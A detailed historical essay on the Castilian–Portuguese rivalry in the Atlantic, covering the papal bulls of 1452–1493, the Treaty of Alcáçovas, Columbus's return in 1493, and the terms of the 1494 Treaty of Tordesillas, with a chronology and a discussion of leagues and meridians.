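# The Treaty of Tordesillas and the papal bulls that divided the world between Spain and Portugal

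## Portugal, Castile and the Atlantic before 1493

The crowns of Castile and Portugal concluded the Treaty of Tordesillas on 7 June 1494 at Tordesillas, near Valladolid. They divided the lands that their sailors had found or might still find in the Atlantic along a north–south line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, with Portugal taking the east and Castile the west. Pope Alexander VI had granted Castile the lands across the ocean a year earlier, and in 1529 the two crowns settled a second line in the Pacific. In 1494 they had seen almost none of what they were dividing. Castile knew some islands in the Caribbean, and Portugal knew the African coast to a little beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Neither knew that a continent lay between Europe and Asia, and they did not consult the people who lived there.

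By 1493, Portugal and Castile had quarrelled for a century and a half over the islands and trade of north-west Africa, and they had made a treaty about them in 1479. When Columbus returned from his first voyage, the king of Portugal used that treaty to claim the lands Columbus had found.

### The Canaries and the Guinea trade

European sailors rediscovered the Canary Islands, off the coast of Morocco, around 1300, and the native Guanches resisted conquest on some of the islands until the 1490s. In 1344 Luis de la Cerda, an admiral of France with Castilian royal ancestry, told Pope Clement VI that he wanted to convert the islanders to Christianity. The pope invested him with the islands and crowned him Prince of Fortunia at Avignon. The kings of Portugal and Castile both claimed the Canaries, but they set their claims aside and promised to help. Luis never took possession, and the two kings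 resumed their dispute.

Castile argued that the Canary Islands had belonged to the Visigothic kings, who ruled the Iberian peninsula before the Muslim conquest of 711, and that the kings of Castile were their heirs. In the early fifteenth century the Norman knight Jean de Béthencourt conquered Lanzarote and held it as a vassal of Castile. A later holder sold his rights to Portugal, and Castile disputed the sale. Popes issued letters favouring first one side and then the other. In 1435 advocates argued the matter before the Council of Basel, a general council of the Church, but did not settle it.

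By that time Portugal and Castile were also competing over the African trade, which was worth more than the Canaries. Portugal had captured the Moroccan port of Ceuta in 1415 and was sending ships down the African coast. In 1441 Portuguese ships brought back the first slaves and gold dust from beyond Cape Bojador, in the western Sahara. Europeans called the country farther south Guinea, and the Venetian trader Cadamosto wrote that no other trade in the world paid so well. The kings of Castile claimed Guinea, like the Canaries, as heirs to the Visigothic kings, and taxed the goods that their own subjects brought home from it.

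In or shortly before the spring of 1454, a Portuguese captain seized an Andalusian ship that had come within a league of Cádiz on its way back from Guinea. The two churchmen who managed the affairs of King John II of Castile (not the Portuguese John II who later received Columbus) demanded the crew, ship and cargo. Castilian ambassadors threatened war unless Portugal gave up the "conquest" of Guinea and of the North African coast. The word meant the right to conquer a region, which a king could claim long before he had an army there. Alfonso V of Portugal replied, with some restraint, that the conquest was his, and urged both sides to keep the peace until they had established whose it was. The Castilian king died in July 1454. His successor, Henry IV, was soon negotiating to marry Alfonso's sister, and Alfonso used the opportunity to seek a ruling from Rome.

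### What a papal bull could do

A papal bull is a formal letter from the pope. The term comes from *bulla*, the lead seal that hung from the letter, and each bull is named after its opening Latin words. Kings had no shared court above them, so the pope, who stood outside their kingdoms, was the closest they had to an arbitrator. He could also punish with excommunication, which cut a person off from the sacraments, or with an interdict, which stopped church services across a whole territory.

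Trade gave the Portuguese another reason to ask for the pope's support. The Lateran Council of 1179 had forbidden Christians to sell arms, iron or ship's timber to Muslims, and some later popes had banned all commerce with unbelievers. A merchant who traded with them needed a papal licence, or else had to buy absolution when he got home. A king who wanted steady trade with Africa therefore wanted the pope to permit it and, if possible, to keep everyone else out. King Alfonso was well regarded in Rome because, after the Turks took Constantinople in 1453, he was the one western monarch who seriously prepared to fight them. In January 1455 Pope Nicholas V gave him permission to trade and forbade other Catholics to go to Guinea without Portuguese leave, on pain of excommunication or interdict.

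Castilian ships sailed despite the threat of excommunication, but their rulers took it seriously. During the war of the 1470s, Queen Isabella of Castile and her husband Ferdinand told their ambassadors in Rome to obtain permission for Castilians to trade with the gold mine and Guinea without being excommunicated.

### The war of 1475–1479 and the Treaty of Alcáçovas

Henry IV of Castile's marriage to a Portuguese princess led to a war between the two kingdoms. When he died in 1474, he left a daughter, Joanna, whom many Castilians believed to be another man's child. His half-sister Isabella took the crown. Alfonso V of Portugal, Joanna's uncle, betrothed himself to her and invaded Castile in 1475.

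Isabella's side did better in the war on land. At sea, the fighting spread to places the two crowns already disputed. Ferdinand and Isabella declared that their predecessors had always held the right to conquer Africa and Guinea and to take a fifth of the goods that came from there, and Castilian merchants used the war to push into the trade. In the Canaries, the Portuguese helped the islanders against the Castilians. In 1478, a Portuguese squadron of eleven ships captured an entire Castilian fleet in the Gulf of Guinea, along with a large cargo of gold. Estimates of the Castilian fleet's size range from eleven to thirty-five ships.

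Isabella and her aunt, Beatrice of Portugal, laid the groundwork for peace at Alcántara in March 1479. On 4 September the envoys concluded two treaties at Alcáçovas, in southern Portugal, in the house where Beatrice was staying. One dealt mostly with dynastic matters. The other renewed a peace of 1431 and added new articles. Under its terms, which closely followed the course of the war, Alfonso renounced the throne of Castile and Castile gave up the African trade.

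The eighth of the new articles covered the Atlantic. Ferdinand and Isabella promised, for themselves and their heirs, never to interfere with Portugal's possession of the trade, lands and gold mines of Guinea, or of Madeira, the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. The promise extended to coasts and islands "discovered or to be discovered", and to whatever anyone should find or conquer "from the Canary Islands down toward Guinea". Castile kept the Canaries, which the treaty lists by name, including the islands it had yet to conquer. Castile also left the conquest of the kingdom of Fez, in Morocco, to Portugal.

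The envoys included detailed terms for enforcing the treaty. Castile had to keep its own subjects out of Guinea, along with any foreigners who fitted out ships in its ports, and punish violators as it punished robbers at sea. A side that broke the treaty owed the other 300,000 gold *doblas*, and the treaty stayed in force whether or not the offender paid. Both sides also swore never to ask the pope to release them from their oath, and not to use a release if he offered one unasked, evidently because each expected the other to seek one.

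Portugal acted on its rights at once. In April 1480 Alfonso ordered his captains to seize any foreign ship they met inside the treaty limits and throw its crew into the sea. Pope Sixtus IV confirmed the Atlantic article in 1481. Alfonso's son John II, who became king that August, sent an expedition to build a fort at Elmina ("the Mine") on the Gold Coast. In 1482 he asked Edward IV of England to keep English ships away from Guinea.

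### Columbus at Lisbon, March 1493

Ferdinand and Isabella kept the treaty as they understood it. Before Columbus sailed in 1492, they forbade him to go to the Mine or anywhere else in Guinea and had the order proclaimed in the ports of Andalusia. He meant to reach Asia by sailing west and believed he had done so.

A storm drove Columbus into the mouth of the Tagus on 4 March 1493. According to his journal, which survives only in a shortened copy that the King's College London site Early Modern Spain publishes in English, he wrote at once to John II, asking leave to bring his ship up to Lisbon and explaining that he had come from the Indies and not from Guinea. He had reason to be careful, because two weeks earlier, in the Azores, a Portuguese captain had locked up half his crew, saying he had the king's orders, and had let them go only after seeing Columbus's commission. At Lisbon, men in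 an armed boat from the king's great ship demanded an account of his voyage. Columbus refused to leave his vessel and again showed his papers.

Columbus met King John II on 9 March 1493 at Valle do Paraíso, nine leagues from Lisbon. John received him with honour, asked him to sit, and seemed pleased that the voyage had gone well, but said he understood that these conquests belonged to him under his treaty with Castile. Columbus answered that he had never seen the treaty and knew only that he must stay away from the Mine and Guinea. The king replied graciously that he was sure they would not need third parties to settle the matter. Pope Alexander VI granted the islands to Castile eight weeks later, in early May.

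The royal chronicler Rui de Pina, who was probably in the room, remembered a less friendly scene. In the translation in Project Gutenberg's *The Northmen, Columbus and Cabot, 985-1503*, the king "felt disgusted and grieved" because he believed that Columbus had made his discovery inside the seas of the Portuguese lordship of Guinea. He also disliked Columbus's boasting, and people now blamed him for having turned down Columbus's proposal for the same voyage some years before. Some of those present urged him to have Columbus killed, arguing that so arrogant a man could easily be drawn into a quarrel and that Castile's enterprise would die with him. The king forbade it and sent Columbus off courteously. Columbus was writing to please Ferdinand and Isabella, who would like to hear that a rival king had honoured their admiral, while Pina wanted to portray the king as God-fearing. But the two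 accounts agree on the king's claim, and neither writer had any motive to invent it.

After Columbus had sailed for home, John began to fit out a fleet under Francisco de Almeida to take the new lands. He held it back when Ferdinand and Isabella asked for talks, but over the following months the two courts and the pope acted knowing that it might still sail.

Modern accounts differ slightly on the basis of King John's claim. The Portuguese navy's account, Marinha, states that he claimed all the lands found south of the Canaries, as Alcáçovas laid down. EBSCO's *Treaty of Tordesillas* states that he raised the possibility that the islands fell within the jurisdiction of Guinea, which was his under both the papal charters and the treaty. The first version depends on latitude. The Canaries lie at about 28 degrees north, and everything Columbus had found lay south of that, so the islands were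 Portuguese if "down toward Guinea" covered the whole ocean below the Canaries, however far west. The second depends on how far Guinea extended. Pina, summarising the treaty in his chronicle, has Guinea running all the way to the Indies, although the treaty never mentions the Indies. On that view, Columbus conceded John's claim when he said in his defence that he had come from the Indies.

Castile read the article more narrowly. In the talks that opened at Barcelona in August 1493, its negotiators accepted that their ships must keep out of the region "from the Canaries down towards Guinea", but treated Columbus's islands as lying outside it. The editor's note in the Project Gutenberg volume similarly limits what Ferdinand and Isabella gave up in 1479 to discovery along the coast of Africa. This reading is probably closer to what the envoys at Alcáçovas intended, since they were ending a fight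 over an African trade and named no place farther west than the Azores. But they set no western limit, and their wording also allows John's reading.

### Meridians and leagues

The pope in May 1493, and the two crowns a year later, tried to draw a better boundary by using a meridian, a line from the north pole to the south pole. All places on a meridian have the same longitude and see noon at the same moment. A meridian clearly separates east from west, but it is difficult to know where it runs. A sailor of the 1490s could work out how far north or south he was from the height of the pole star, if the sea was calm enough to measure it. To find his longitude, he would have had to compare his local time with the time at another place, and no clock of the period could keep time on a ship. Instead, he judged his speed by eye, multiplied it by the hours sailed, and marked the distance on a chart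 along his compass course.

Columbus's journal shows how widely competent navigators could disagree about a ship's position. On 10 February 1493, on the way home, the pilots on his own ship placed her 150 leagues nearer to Castile than he did. When they sighted land five days later, some of the crew took it for Madeira and others for the coast of Portugal. Columbus correctly said it was one of the Azores. That May, the pope placed his line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands, a shorter distance than the 150 leagues between Columbus's estimate and his pilots'.

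The length of a league varied. Columbus counted four miles to the league, so his journal records a night's run of 56 miles as 14 leagues. Historians usually take his mile to be the Roman one of about 4,850 feet, which makes his league 5.9 kilometres. James Kelley argues for a mile about a sixth shorter, and so a league of 4.9 kilometres, a view favoured in the notes at Early Modern Spain. Geographers defined the league by the size of the earth, commonly counting 16⅔ or 17½ leagues to one degree of the equator. A distance of 370 leagues is 22.2 degrees by the first figure and 21.1 by the second.

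### Chronology, 1455–1750

- 1455: Pope Nicholas V grants Portugal exclusive rights in Guinea.
- 1456: Pope Calixtus III confirms the grant.
- 1475: Alfonso V of Portugal invades Castile.
- 1478: A Portuguese squadron captures a Castilian fleet in the Gulf of Guinea.
- 1479: Castile and Portugal make peace at Alcáçovas.
- 1481: Pope Sixtus IV confirms the Atlantic article of that treaty.
- 1492: Columbus reaches the Bahamas, Cuba and Hispaniola.
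- March 1493: John II tells Columbus that the new lands are Portugal's.
- May 1493: Pope Alexander VI grants them to Castile and sets a line 100 leagues out.
- September 1493: Alexander extends the grant to lands that Castile may reach in Indian waters.
- June 1494: The two crowns agree at Tordesillas on a line 370 leagues out.
- 1495: They make new plans for a joint voyage to find the line, which never sails.
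- 1500: Pedro Álvares Cabral lands in Brazil and claims it for Portugal.
- 1506: Pope Julius II confirms the Treaty of Tordesillas.
- 1512: Portuguese ships reach the Moluccas, the clove islands of present-day Indonesia.
- 1514: Pope Leo X grants Portugal the lands that it reaches by sailing east.
- 1521: The survivors of Magellan's expedition reach the Moluccas from the other side, for Spain.
- 1524: Spanish and Portuguese experts meet near Badajoz and fail to agree on who owns the islands.
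- 1529: Charles V gives up his claim to them at Zaragoza for 350,000 ducats.
- 1565: Spain begins to settle the Philippines, on Portugal's side of the line of 1529.
- 1580: Philip II of Spain takes the Portuguese crown.
- 1609: Hugo Grotius publishes *The Free Sea* against the Portuguese monopoly in the East.
- 1640: Portugal breaks away from Spain.
- 1680: The Portuguese found Colônia do Sacramento on the Río de la Plata.
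- 1750: Spain and Portugal abolish the line of demarcation in the Treaty of Madrid.

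## How the papal bulls of 1455 to 1493 granted unknown lands

Between 1452 and 1493, four popes issued eight bulls granting rights over lands that few or no Europeans had seen. The first four gave these rights to Portugal, and the last four, all issued in 1493, gave them to Castile. Alexander VI modeled his first grant to Castile on the Portuguese grants, and by September he had revoked part of the Portuguese grants. Three of the eight bulls are named *Inter caetera* ("among other things") and can be distinguished only by date.

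### The grants to Portugal

In *Dum diversas*, of 18 June 1452, Nicholas V gave Alfonso V of Portugal full power to attack Muslims, pagans and other unbelievers wherever they lived, to take their kingdoms and goods for himself and his heirs, and to reduce them to perpetual slavery. The bull set no boundary and did not forbid other Christian kings to do the same. The previous pope, Eugenius IV, had been more cautious. In 1443 he had stayed neutral between Portugal and Castile over Africa. He had also tried to prevent the enslavement of Canary Islanders who became Christians, partly because he feared that the threat of capture would keep others from converting.

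With *Romanus pontifex*, of 8 January 1455, Nicholas tied this power to a region and made it exclusive. Portugal's right of conquest now extended from Capes Bojador and Nao, on the Saharan coast, through all Guinea and "beyond toward that southern shore", a phrase that probably did not refer to a particular place. The right covered harbours and seas as well as land. Alfonso, his heirs and his uncle Prince Henry, who had sent out most of the ships, could make laws there, levy tribute and license other traders. Nobody else could sail, trade or fish there without their permission. Excommunicated offenders could not obtain absolution until they had compensated the Portuguese or reached an agreement with them. The penalties took effect two months after the bull was posted on the doors of the church at Lisbon, so they also bound Castilian sailors who had not heard of it.

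Nicholas granted Portugal only what it took from "infidels or pagans", though he made no separate exception for the lands of Christian princes. He allowed Alfonso to found churches and send out willing priests, but did not order him to convert anyone. He noted with approval that many Africans whom the Portuguese had brought home, some by force and some by purchase, had become Christians. He also wrote that he was acting of his own accord and not at Alfonso's request, a formula that spared the recipient the ordinary taxes and that Alexander VI repeated in 1493. Popes rarely made such grants without a petition, however, and Alfonso had almost certainly submitted one.

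Alfonso and Henry openly petitioned for the next bull, the *Inter caetera* of 13 March 1456. In it, Calixtus III confirmed *Romanus pontifex* and gave the Order of Christ, a Portuguese military order that Henry governed, control of church affairs in the new lands. The head of the order's clergy could appoint priests and excommunicate people there, much as a bishop could. Calixtus extended this authority past Guinea "all the way to the Indians". Historians disagree about whom he meant. The Portuguese hoped to find the subjects of Prester John, a legendary Christian king whom Europeans placed sometimes in Abyssinia and sometimes in Asia. By 1485 the Portuguese were looking to Asia. Their ambassador told the pope that year that their ships were within a few days' sail of the Arabian Gulf and the Christians of Asia. This extension was the nearest thing Portugal had to a papal title on the way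 to India, but it covered only church matters.

Sixtus IV confirmed both bulls in *Aeterni regis* on 21 June 1481 and added the article of the Treaty of Alcáçovas in which Castile promised to leave Guinea and the Portuguese islands alone. He told three Portuguese bishops to use church penalties against anyone, of any rank, who hindered Portugal in these rights, so a Castilian ruler who broke the promise could now be punished by the Church as well as challenged by Portugal. The timing suited Prince John, the future John II, who was running the African trade for his father and was about to restart the voyages south after a long pause.

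### The bulls of May 1493

A letter by Columbus describing his voyage had reached Rome by 18 April 1493. Ferdinand and Isabella apparently sent the pope their own report as soon as they knew of the discoveries and of King John's claim to them. They had reason to expect a favourable answer. Alexander VI, born Rodrigo Borgia, came from Valencia, one of Ferdinand's lands. While Alexander was a cardinal, Ferdinand had let him accumulate Spanish bishoprics and had made Alexander's eldest son Duke of Gandía. A younger son, Juan, had since inherited the duchy and was about to marry Ferdinand's cousin. On 25 April the pope had joined an alliance with Milan and Venice that conflicted with Spanish policy in Italy, and he was anxious to make amends.

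In the *Inter caetera* of 3 May, Alexander told the story much as Columbus had. The admiral had sailed west "toward the Indians" and found peaceful people who went naked, ate no meat and believed in one God, in islands that held gold and spices. The pope gave these lands, and any others that Castile's envoys might find, to Ferdinand and Isabella and their heirs as rulers of Castile and León. The grant gave nothing to Aragon, Ferdinand's own kingdom, and excluded any land that a Christian ruler actually held. Anyone who went to the new lands without Castile's permission, to trade or for any other reason, was automatically excommunicated.

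Alexander also commanded the two monarchs to send learned and God-fearing men to teach the inhabitants the Catholic faith and good morals, a firmer duty than Nicholas had laid on Portugal. Weckmann and Heffernan's encyclopedia article *Alexandrine Bulls* treats conversion as the condition on which the crowns received their lands, but Alexander set no penalty for neglecting the duty and did not provide for taking the lands back. Ferdinand and Isabella took the duty seriously enough to appoint a friar, Bernardo Boyl, to sail with Columbus on his second voyage.

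Alexander took some care over Portugal's position in the 3 May text. He recalled that earlier popes had granted the Portuguese kings privileges in "Africa, Guinea, and the Gold Mine", and he gave Castile the same privileges in its own discoveries. He added that his gift took away "no right acquired by any Christian prince". *Eximiae devotionis*, also dated 3 May, restates the clause about equal privileges at greater length and adds little else.

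The *Inter caetera* of 4 May has the same long preamble, but the working clauses are different.

| | *Inter caetera*, 3 May 1493 | *Inter caetera*, 4 May 1493 |
|---|---|---|
| Lands granted | Those that Castile's envoys had found or would find in the west, toward the Indies | All islands and mainlands, found or to be found, beyond a line 100 leagues "towards the west and south" of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands |
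| Lands excepted | Those that a Christian ruler actually held | Those that a Christian king or prince actually held by Christmas 1492 |
| Rights of other princes | Any right already acquired | Only the rights of a prince in actual possession by Christmas 1492 |
| Portugal's earlier grants | Named | Not mentioned |
| Who must stay away | Everyone, from lands that Castile had found | Everyone, including emperors and kings, from everything beyond the line |

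The change to the rights of other princes hurt Portugal most. Under the 3 May wording, John II could argue that the bulls of 1455 and 1481 had given him a right to lands still "to be discovered", and that Alexander had left this right intact. Under the 4 May wording, a right to land beyond the line did not count unless someone had already occupied the land. The Christmas date also meant that John could gain nothing by sending out the fleet he was preparing under Almeida, since it would arrive too late to occupy any land in time. (Weckmann and Heffernan attach the Christmas date to the bull of September 1493, but it first appears in the 4 May bull.) According to Princeton University Library's *Lines of Demarcation*, Portugal objected because the pope had overlooked its status and rights.

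In his bull of 4 May 1493, Alexander VI gave Castile everything beyond the line but gave Portugal nothing on the near side. He did not mention Portugal by name or forbid Castile to explore east of the line. He therefore did not divide the world between the two crowns, though popular accounts often say he did. Weckmann and Heffernan describe the line as a definition of two spheres of influence, which fits the treaty of 1494 better than the bull.

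### Why "west and south" cannot fix a meridian

Alexander's line was to run from pole to pole, so it was a meridian, and its longitude alone determines its position. The bull placed it 100 leagues "west and south" of the islands, but a distance to the south doesn't help locate a meridian, because every meridian extends both north and south of the islands. Reading the phrase as "south-west" doesn't work either. A point 100 leagues south-west of an island is only about 71 leagues farther west, so a meridian through it would fall well short of the distance in the bull.

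Even without the words "and south", the description fits several lines, because the islands do not share a longitude. The Azores lie mostly west of the Cape Verde Islands, and the easternmost of the Azores is on roughly the same meridian as Santo Antão, the westernmost Cape Verde island. If a league is 5.9 kilometres, a line 100 leagues west of Santo Antão falls at about 31 degrees west, while a line 100 leagues west of Flores, at the western end of the Azores, falls at about 38 degrees west. Part of the difference arises because meridians converge towards the poles, so 100 leagues cover more degrees at the latitude of the Azores than at that of Cape Verde. The two lines are some 800 kilometres apart at the equator.

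Pope Alexander wrote that the line should be 100 leagues from "any of the islands". A line measured from Santo Antão would be much too close to Flores, almost touching it. A line measured from Flores fits the wording best because it is at least 100 leagues from every island, but Alexander did not name Flores or any other single island.

The phrase "west and south" probably got into the bull through careless editing. In *Eximiae devotionis*, and in another bull of that summer appointing Boyl as missionary, the pope described the new lands as lying towards "the western parts and the ocean sea". Geographers of the time thought the Ocean Sea lay mainly around the equator, and Columbus intended to explore southwards on his next voyage, so "west and south" was a sensible description of where Castile's ships might go. Someone then used the same words for the distance between the islands and the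 line, where they made no sense.

### When the clerks wrote them, and for whom

Alexander granted the new lands in the *Inter caetera* dated 3 May and rewrote the grant in the one dated 4 May, but judging by the clerks' marks, work on issuing the two bulls began about two months apart. The clerks noted on each draft the month in which this work began: April for the bull of 3 May, June for that of 4 May, and July for *Eximiae devotionis*. The official who signed for the papal scribes changed every three months, so his signature also helps to date a bull. A deputy signed the June bull, and a diary kept at the papal court records that the regular official was ill at that time.

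Surviving letters support this order. On 17 May the pope's secretary sent the first bull to the papal ambassador in Spain and told him to impress on Ferdinand and Isabella how hard the pope was trying to satisfy them. On 19 July a notary at Barcelona certified a copy of the 4 May bull. On 4 August the monarchs sent Columbus a copy to take on his voyage and show wherever he went. No one knows why the clerks backdated two of the three bulls.

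The real dates put several weeks between the two versions, and in that time Castile learned more about what Portugal wanted. John II had sent an envoy, Ruy de Sande, to ask that the boundary follow the latitude of the Canaries, with the ocean to the south left to Portugal. The 3 May bull did not protect Castile against that proposal because it covered discoveries in the west and did not mention the south. The replacement bull covered both west and south.

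The line also came from Castile. On 28 May, before the clerks in Rome had begun the second *Inter caetera*, Ferdinand and Isabella confirmed Columbus's privileges and declared that the ocean was theirs west of a line running from pole to pole through the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. This version did not include the extra hundred leagues. On 5 September they wrote to Columbus about the line he had told them was to be in the pope's bull, so the added distance was very probably his idea. According to Weckmann and Heffernan, Columbus chose the place because he believed he had found "a great change in the sky, the stars, the air temperature" and the sea there. He may have believed this, but it is doubtful that it was his reason in 1493.

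The most likely explanation is that the Castilian court decided what it needed and the pope's clerks put it into the proper form. The evidence is circumstantial, consisting of the order of events and a few letters, but all of it supports this account. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in the seventeenth century, and Ludwig von Pastor, the historian of the papacy, around 1900, described Alexander as an arbitrator. That is hard to accept, because an arbitrator hears both sides, whereas Alexander addressed all four bulls to Ferdinand and Isabella alone and revised the terms in their favour each time. Other historians have suggested that he intervened to keep the peace among Christians, but the bulls increased the friction with Portugal.

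### *Dudum siquidem* and the way to India

In the letter of 5 September, Ferdinand and Isabella also asked Columbus whether the bull needed amending. They had heard that rich islands, or even a mainland, might lie between the Cape of Good Hope and the line, and talks with Portuguese envoys had opened at Barcelona in August. Columbus's answer has to be guessed from what followed. On 26 September, while the talks continued, Alexander issued *Dudum siquidem*.

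He explained that Castile's captains, sailing west or south, might land in the East and discover places that belonged to India. He therefore extended the grant to every land they reached by those routes, "whether they be in western parts" or in the south, the east or India. Castile could take possession of these places and defend them against anyone. Nobody else could go there to sail, fish or look for land without Castile's permission, again on pain of automatic excommunication.

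Alexander then cancelled all earlier papal grants in those regions to kings, princes or religious orders, wherever the holder had not taken "actual and real possession", which required more than having once sailed there. He named no one, but Portugal was the only rival with such grants, and the mention of religious orders fits the Order of Christ.

The bull of September 1493 threatened nearly everything Portugal hoped to gain from its African voyages. Bartolomeu Dias had rounded the Cape of Good Hope in 1488, but the Portuguese held nothing beyond it, and Vasco da Gama did not reach India until 1498. Under the bull, Dias's voyage gave Portugal no claim to any coast he had passed. The bull also voided the old grants "beyond" Guinea and "to the Indians" wherever Portugal had not yet settled or conquered. If a Castilian ship reached India first by sailing west, India would be Castile's, and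 Portuguese sailors who arrived later by way of Africa would be trespassing and would incur excommunication. The line in the Atlantic did not protect them, because it limited Castile's zone only on the eastern side, and a Castilian ship could cross it and keep sailing west. In 1534 Columbus's son Ferdinand used the bull to argue that everything from the Cape of Good Hope eastwards belonged to Spain.

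Weckmann and Heffernan call this fourth bull unreasonable and blame pressure from Ferdinand. Oddly, neither of the two sealed originals that survive in Seville has the usual note of registration, and searches of the Vatican registers have not turned up a copy. Alexander did not mention the line of demarcation in the bull, but he expressly confirmed his earlier grant with all its clauses, which counts against one historian's inference that he had abandoned the line.

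John II failed to prevent the bull. He may have been preoccupied with the succession, since he was trying to have his illegitimate son Jorge recognised as heir and wanted him to marry a Castilian princess.

### Sovereignty, fief or mission

Readers of the 1493 bulls have disagreed about what kind of right Castile received. The plainest answer is sovereignty, because Alexander gave the lands with their "cities, camps, places, and villages" and made Ferdinand and Isabella lords of them with "authority, and jurisdiction of every kind". He wrote as if the existing governments there would give way. Theologians soon took up the separate question of whether a pope could do this.

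A second possibility is that Castile held the lands as a fief, as a vassal holds an estate from a lord. In the *Inter caetera* of 3 May, Alexander "invested" the monarchs with the lands, the usual term for granting a fief. He used "invest" or "investiture" three times in that bull but not at all in the one of 4 May, perhaps because Castile did not want to look like the pope's vassal. That explanation is weakened by *Dudum siquidem*, in which Alexander recalled that he had "invested" Ferdinand and Isabella with the lands. Either the clerks did not think the difference important or they were working from the older text.

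Weckmann and Heffernan extend the feudal reading further back, tracing the bulls to the Donation of Constantine, an eighth-century forgery in which the Roman emperor supposedly gave the popes authority over various islands, among other things. From it the papal court developed what medievalists call the omni-insular doctrine, which held that islands belonged to the pope. Urban II first used it in 1091, when he granted the Lipari islands to an abbot and Corsica to the bishop of Pisa. Later popes gave islands to princes in return for tribute, including the Canaries, which Clement VI gave to Luis de la Cerda in 1344.

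The Canaries are a good precedent because they too were Atlantic islands with pagan inhabitants. The wording of 1493 fits the theory less well. Alexander asked for no tribute, and he based his authority on Saint Peter and his own position as vicar of Christ, without mentioning Constantine. He also granted mainlands, a word the clerks inserted repeatedly in the 4 May text. Weckmann and Heffernan also argue that the bulls could not have established exclusive sovereignty over the Americas, because everyone thought Columbus's islands lay off the coast of Asia. But Alexander seems to have allowed for that mistake on 4 May, when he granted the lands whether they lay towards India or "towards any other quarter".

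On the narrowest reading, Castile received only the exclusive right to send missionaries and whatever control it needed to protect them. The Belgian jurist Ernest Nys partly supported this reading by denying that the bulls conferred sovereignty at all. Pastor accepted the grant but thought it tacitly assumed the inhabitants' free consent, because Alexander had mentioned such consent in a similar bull for Portugal in 1497. But that bull also gave Portugal full power to conquer. The 1493 texts also give the missionary reading little support. Preaching is the stated purpose of the grant, but the clause that transfers the lands does not limit the transfer to that purpose, and the ban on other visitors mentions trade first.

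Ferdinand and Isabella did not behave like anyone's vassals, and in a grant to Columbus in 1497 they said they recognised no superior in temporal matters. They hardly needed the pope's help to hold islands their own men had already occupied, but he could give them a claim to places Columbus had not yet found and cancel what earlier popes had promised to Portugal.

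## What the Treaty of Tordesillas said

John II of Portugal took his complaint about the papal bulls to Ferdinand and Isabella instead of to the pope. Alexander VI had favoured Castile throughout 1493, and John had little reason to expect better from a fifth bull. The two crowns began talks in August 1493, a month before the last bull, and reached an agreement without the pope in June 1494.

### Ten months of talks

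Ferdinand and Isabella learned of Almeida's fleet from the Duke of Medina Sidonia, and sent Lope de Herrera to ask John to keep it at home until the two courts had settled whose seas contained the discoveries. John sent two ambassadors to Barcelona, Pero Dias and Rui de Pina, who chronicled John's meeting with Columbus. There Castile asked Portugal to stay away from Castile's discoveries, as Castile stayed away from Guinea. The talks failed, and Ferdinand and Isabella wrote to Columbus that the ambassadors did not know what belonged to Castile. In November they sent a lavish embassy to Portugal under Pedro de Ayala and García de Carvajal, whose brother was their ambassador in Rome, but it also achieved nothing.

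On 8 March 1494 John gave full powers to three new envoys, who dealt directly with Ferdinand and Isabella at Medina del Campo. The envoys complained that the pope's line, 100 leagues out, left too little room for the Portuguese ships that were always sailing to the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. They asked for a meridian halfway between the Cape Verde Islands and Columbus's discoveries, and the monarchs agreed to 370 leagues. Ferdinand and Isabella appointed their own commissioners only on 5 June, two days before the signing. The monarchs had probably settled the main terms in person by then and needed the commissioners only to draw up the text and swear to it.

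Three men signed for Castile: Enrique Enríquez, chief steward of the royal household; Gutierre de Cárdenas, one of the two heads of the treasury; and Rodrigo Maldonado, a lawyer who had negotiated the Treaty of Alcáçovas fifteen years earlier. Ruy de Sousa signed for Portugal with his son João, who kept the court supplied with provisions, and Ayres de Almada, a judge of civil cases. According to Guampedia, an online encyclopedia of Guam, two teams of geographers and other experts advised them. The treaty names no advisers, but one of the Portuguese witnesses was Duarte Pacheco, whom historians usually identify with the navigator Duarte Pacheco Pereira.

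The two sides signed another treaty on the same day, about fishing off the Saharan coast between Cape Bojador and the Rio do Ouro. They also agreed which parts of Muslim North Africa each could attack. According to World History Encyclopedia, Portugal was free to act in Morocco west and south of Melilla, while Castile claimed Melilla and the coast opposite the Canaries.

### The line and the two zones

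The commissioners began by stating that the crowns disagreed about who owned lands "yet to be discovered" (*está por descubrir* in the Spanish original). The dispute was therefore mainly about places that no European had seen. The usual English translation nearly reverses the meaning by describing the lands as "discovered in the ocean sea up to the present day".

Castile and Portugal agreed to draw a straight line across the ocean from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. The distance could be measured in degrees or in whatever other way seemed best and quickest, but it could not exceed 370 leagues. This limit protected Castile, which would have lost territory with every extra league. Each crown would keep forever whatever its ships had found or would find on its side of the line, with Portugal to the east and Castile to the west. Each also recognised the other's side,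 which gave Portugal a zone that the pope's bull had not.

From that day on, neither crown was to send ships into the other's zone to look for land, trade or conquer. The commissioners expected some ships to find land there anyway. Any land that a Castilian ship found east of the line belonged to Portugal, and Ferdinand and Isabella had to order its immediate surrender. John had the same duty for land that his ships found to the west. These rules applied whether the captain had crossed the line by accident or on purpose. Neither crown therefore had anything to gain from trespassing, provided that both agreed on where the ship had been.

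### The voyage to mark it

To find the line, the crowns were to send two or four caravels, the small ships the Portuguese used for exploring, half from each side. The ships had to meet at Gran Canaria within ten months, by early April 1495. Each crown would supply the same number of pilots, sailors and astrologers, the last for their knowledge of astronomy. Some of each side's men would travel in the other side's ships so that they could observe the sea, the winds and the compass courses together.

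From Gran Canaria the ships would sail to the Cape Verde Islands and then due west for 370 leagues. The English translation mistakenly gives 370 "degrees" where the Spanish has *leguas* (leagues). The experts were to fix the position of the end point by the height of the sun or the pole star, the length of each day's run, or any other method they could agree on. Since the sun and the star give only latitude, they would have had to rely on the daily runs.

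The experts would then sign a record of the line's position, and neither crown nor its successors could ever dispute or move it. If the line crossed an island or a mainland, the two sides would put up a tower or other marker where it first met the land, and more markers in a straight line across the country. Neither crown's subjects were to pass the markers into the other's territory. The voyage to locate the line never took place.

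### Castile's right of passage

Castilian ships had to cross Portugal's zone to reach Castile's. The commissioners described the seas east of the line, as well as the lands, as belonging to the king of Portugal, so Castile needed his permission to sail there. The treaty permanently allowed Castilian ships to cross in either direction, at any time and without hindrance, to explore, conquer or trade beyond the line.

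Under this permission, Castilian ships had to take a direct course to their destination unless bad weather forced them off it. They could not take possession of anything the Portuguese had found on that side, and anything new they found on the way belonged to Portugal. Only Castile received this right, although World History Encyclopedia describes it as open to the ships of either country. Portuguese ships bound for Africa or India did not have to enter Castile's zone.

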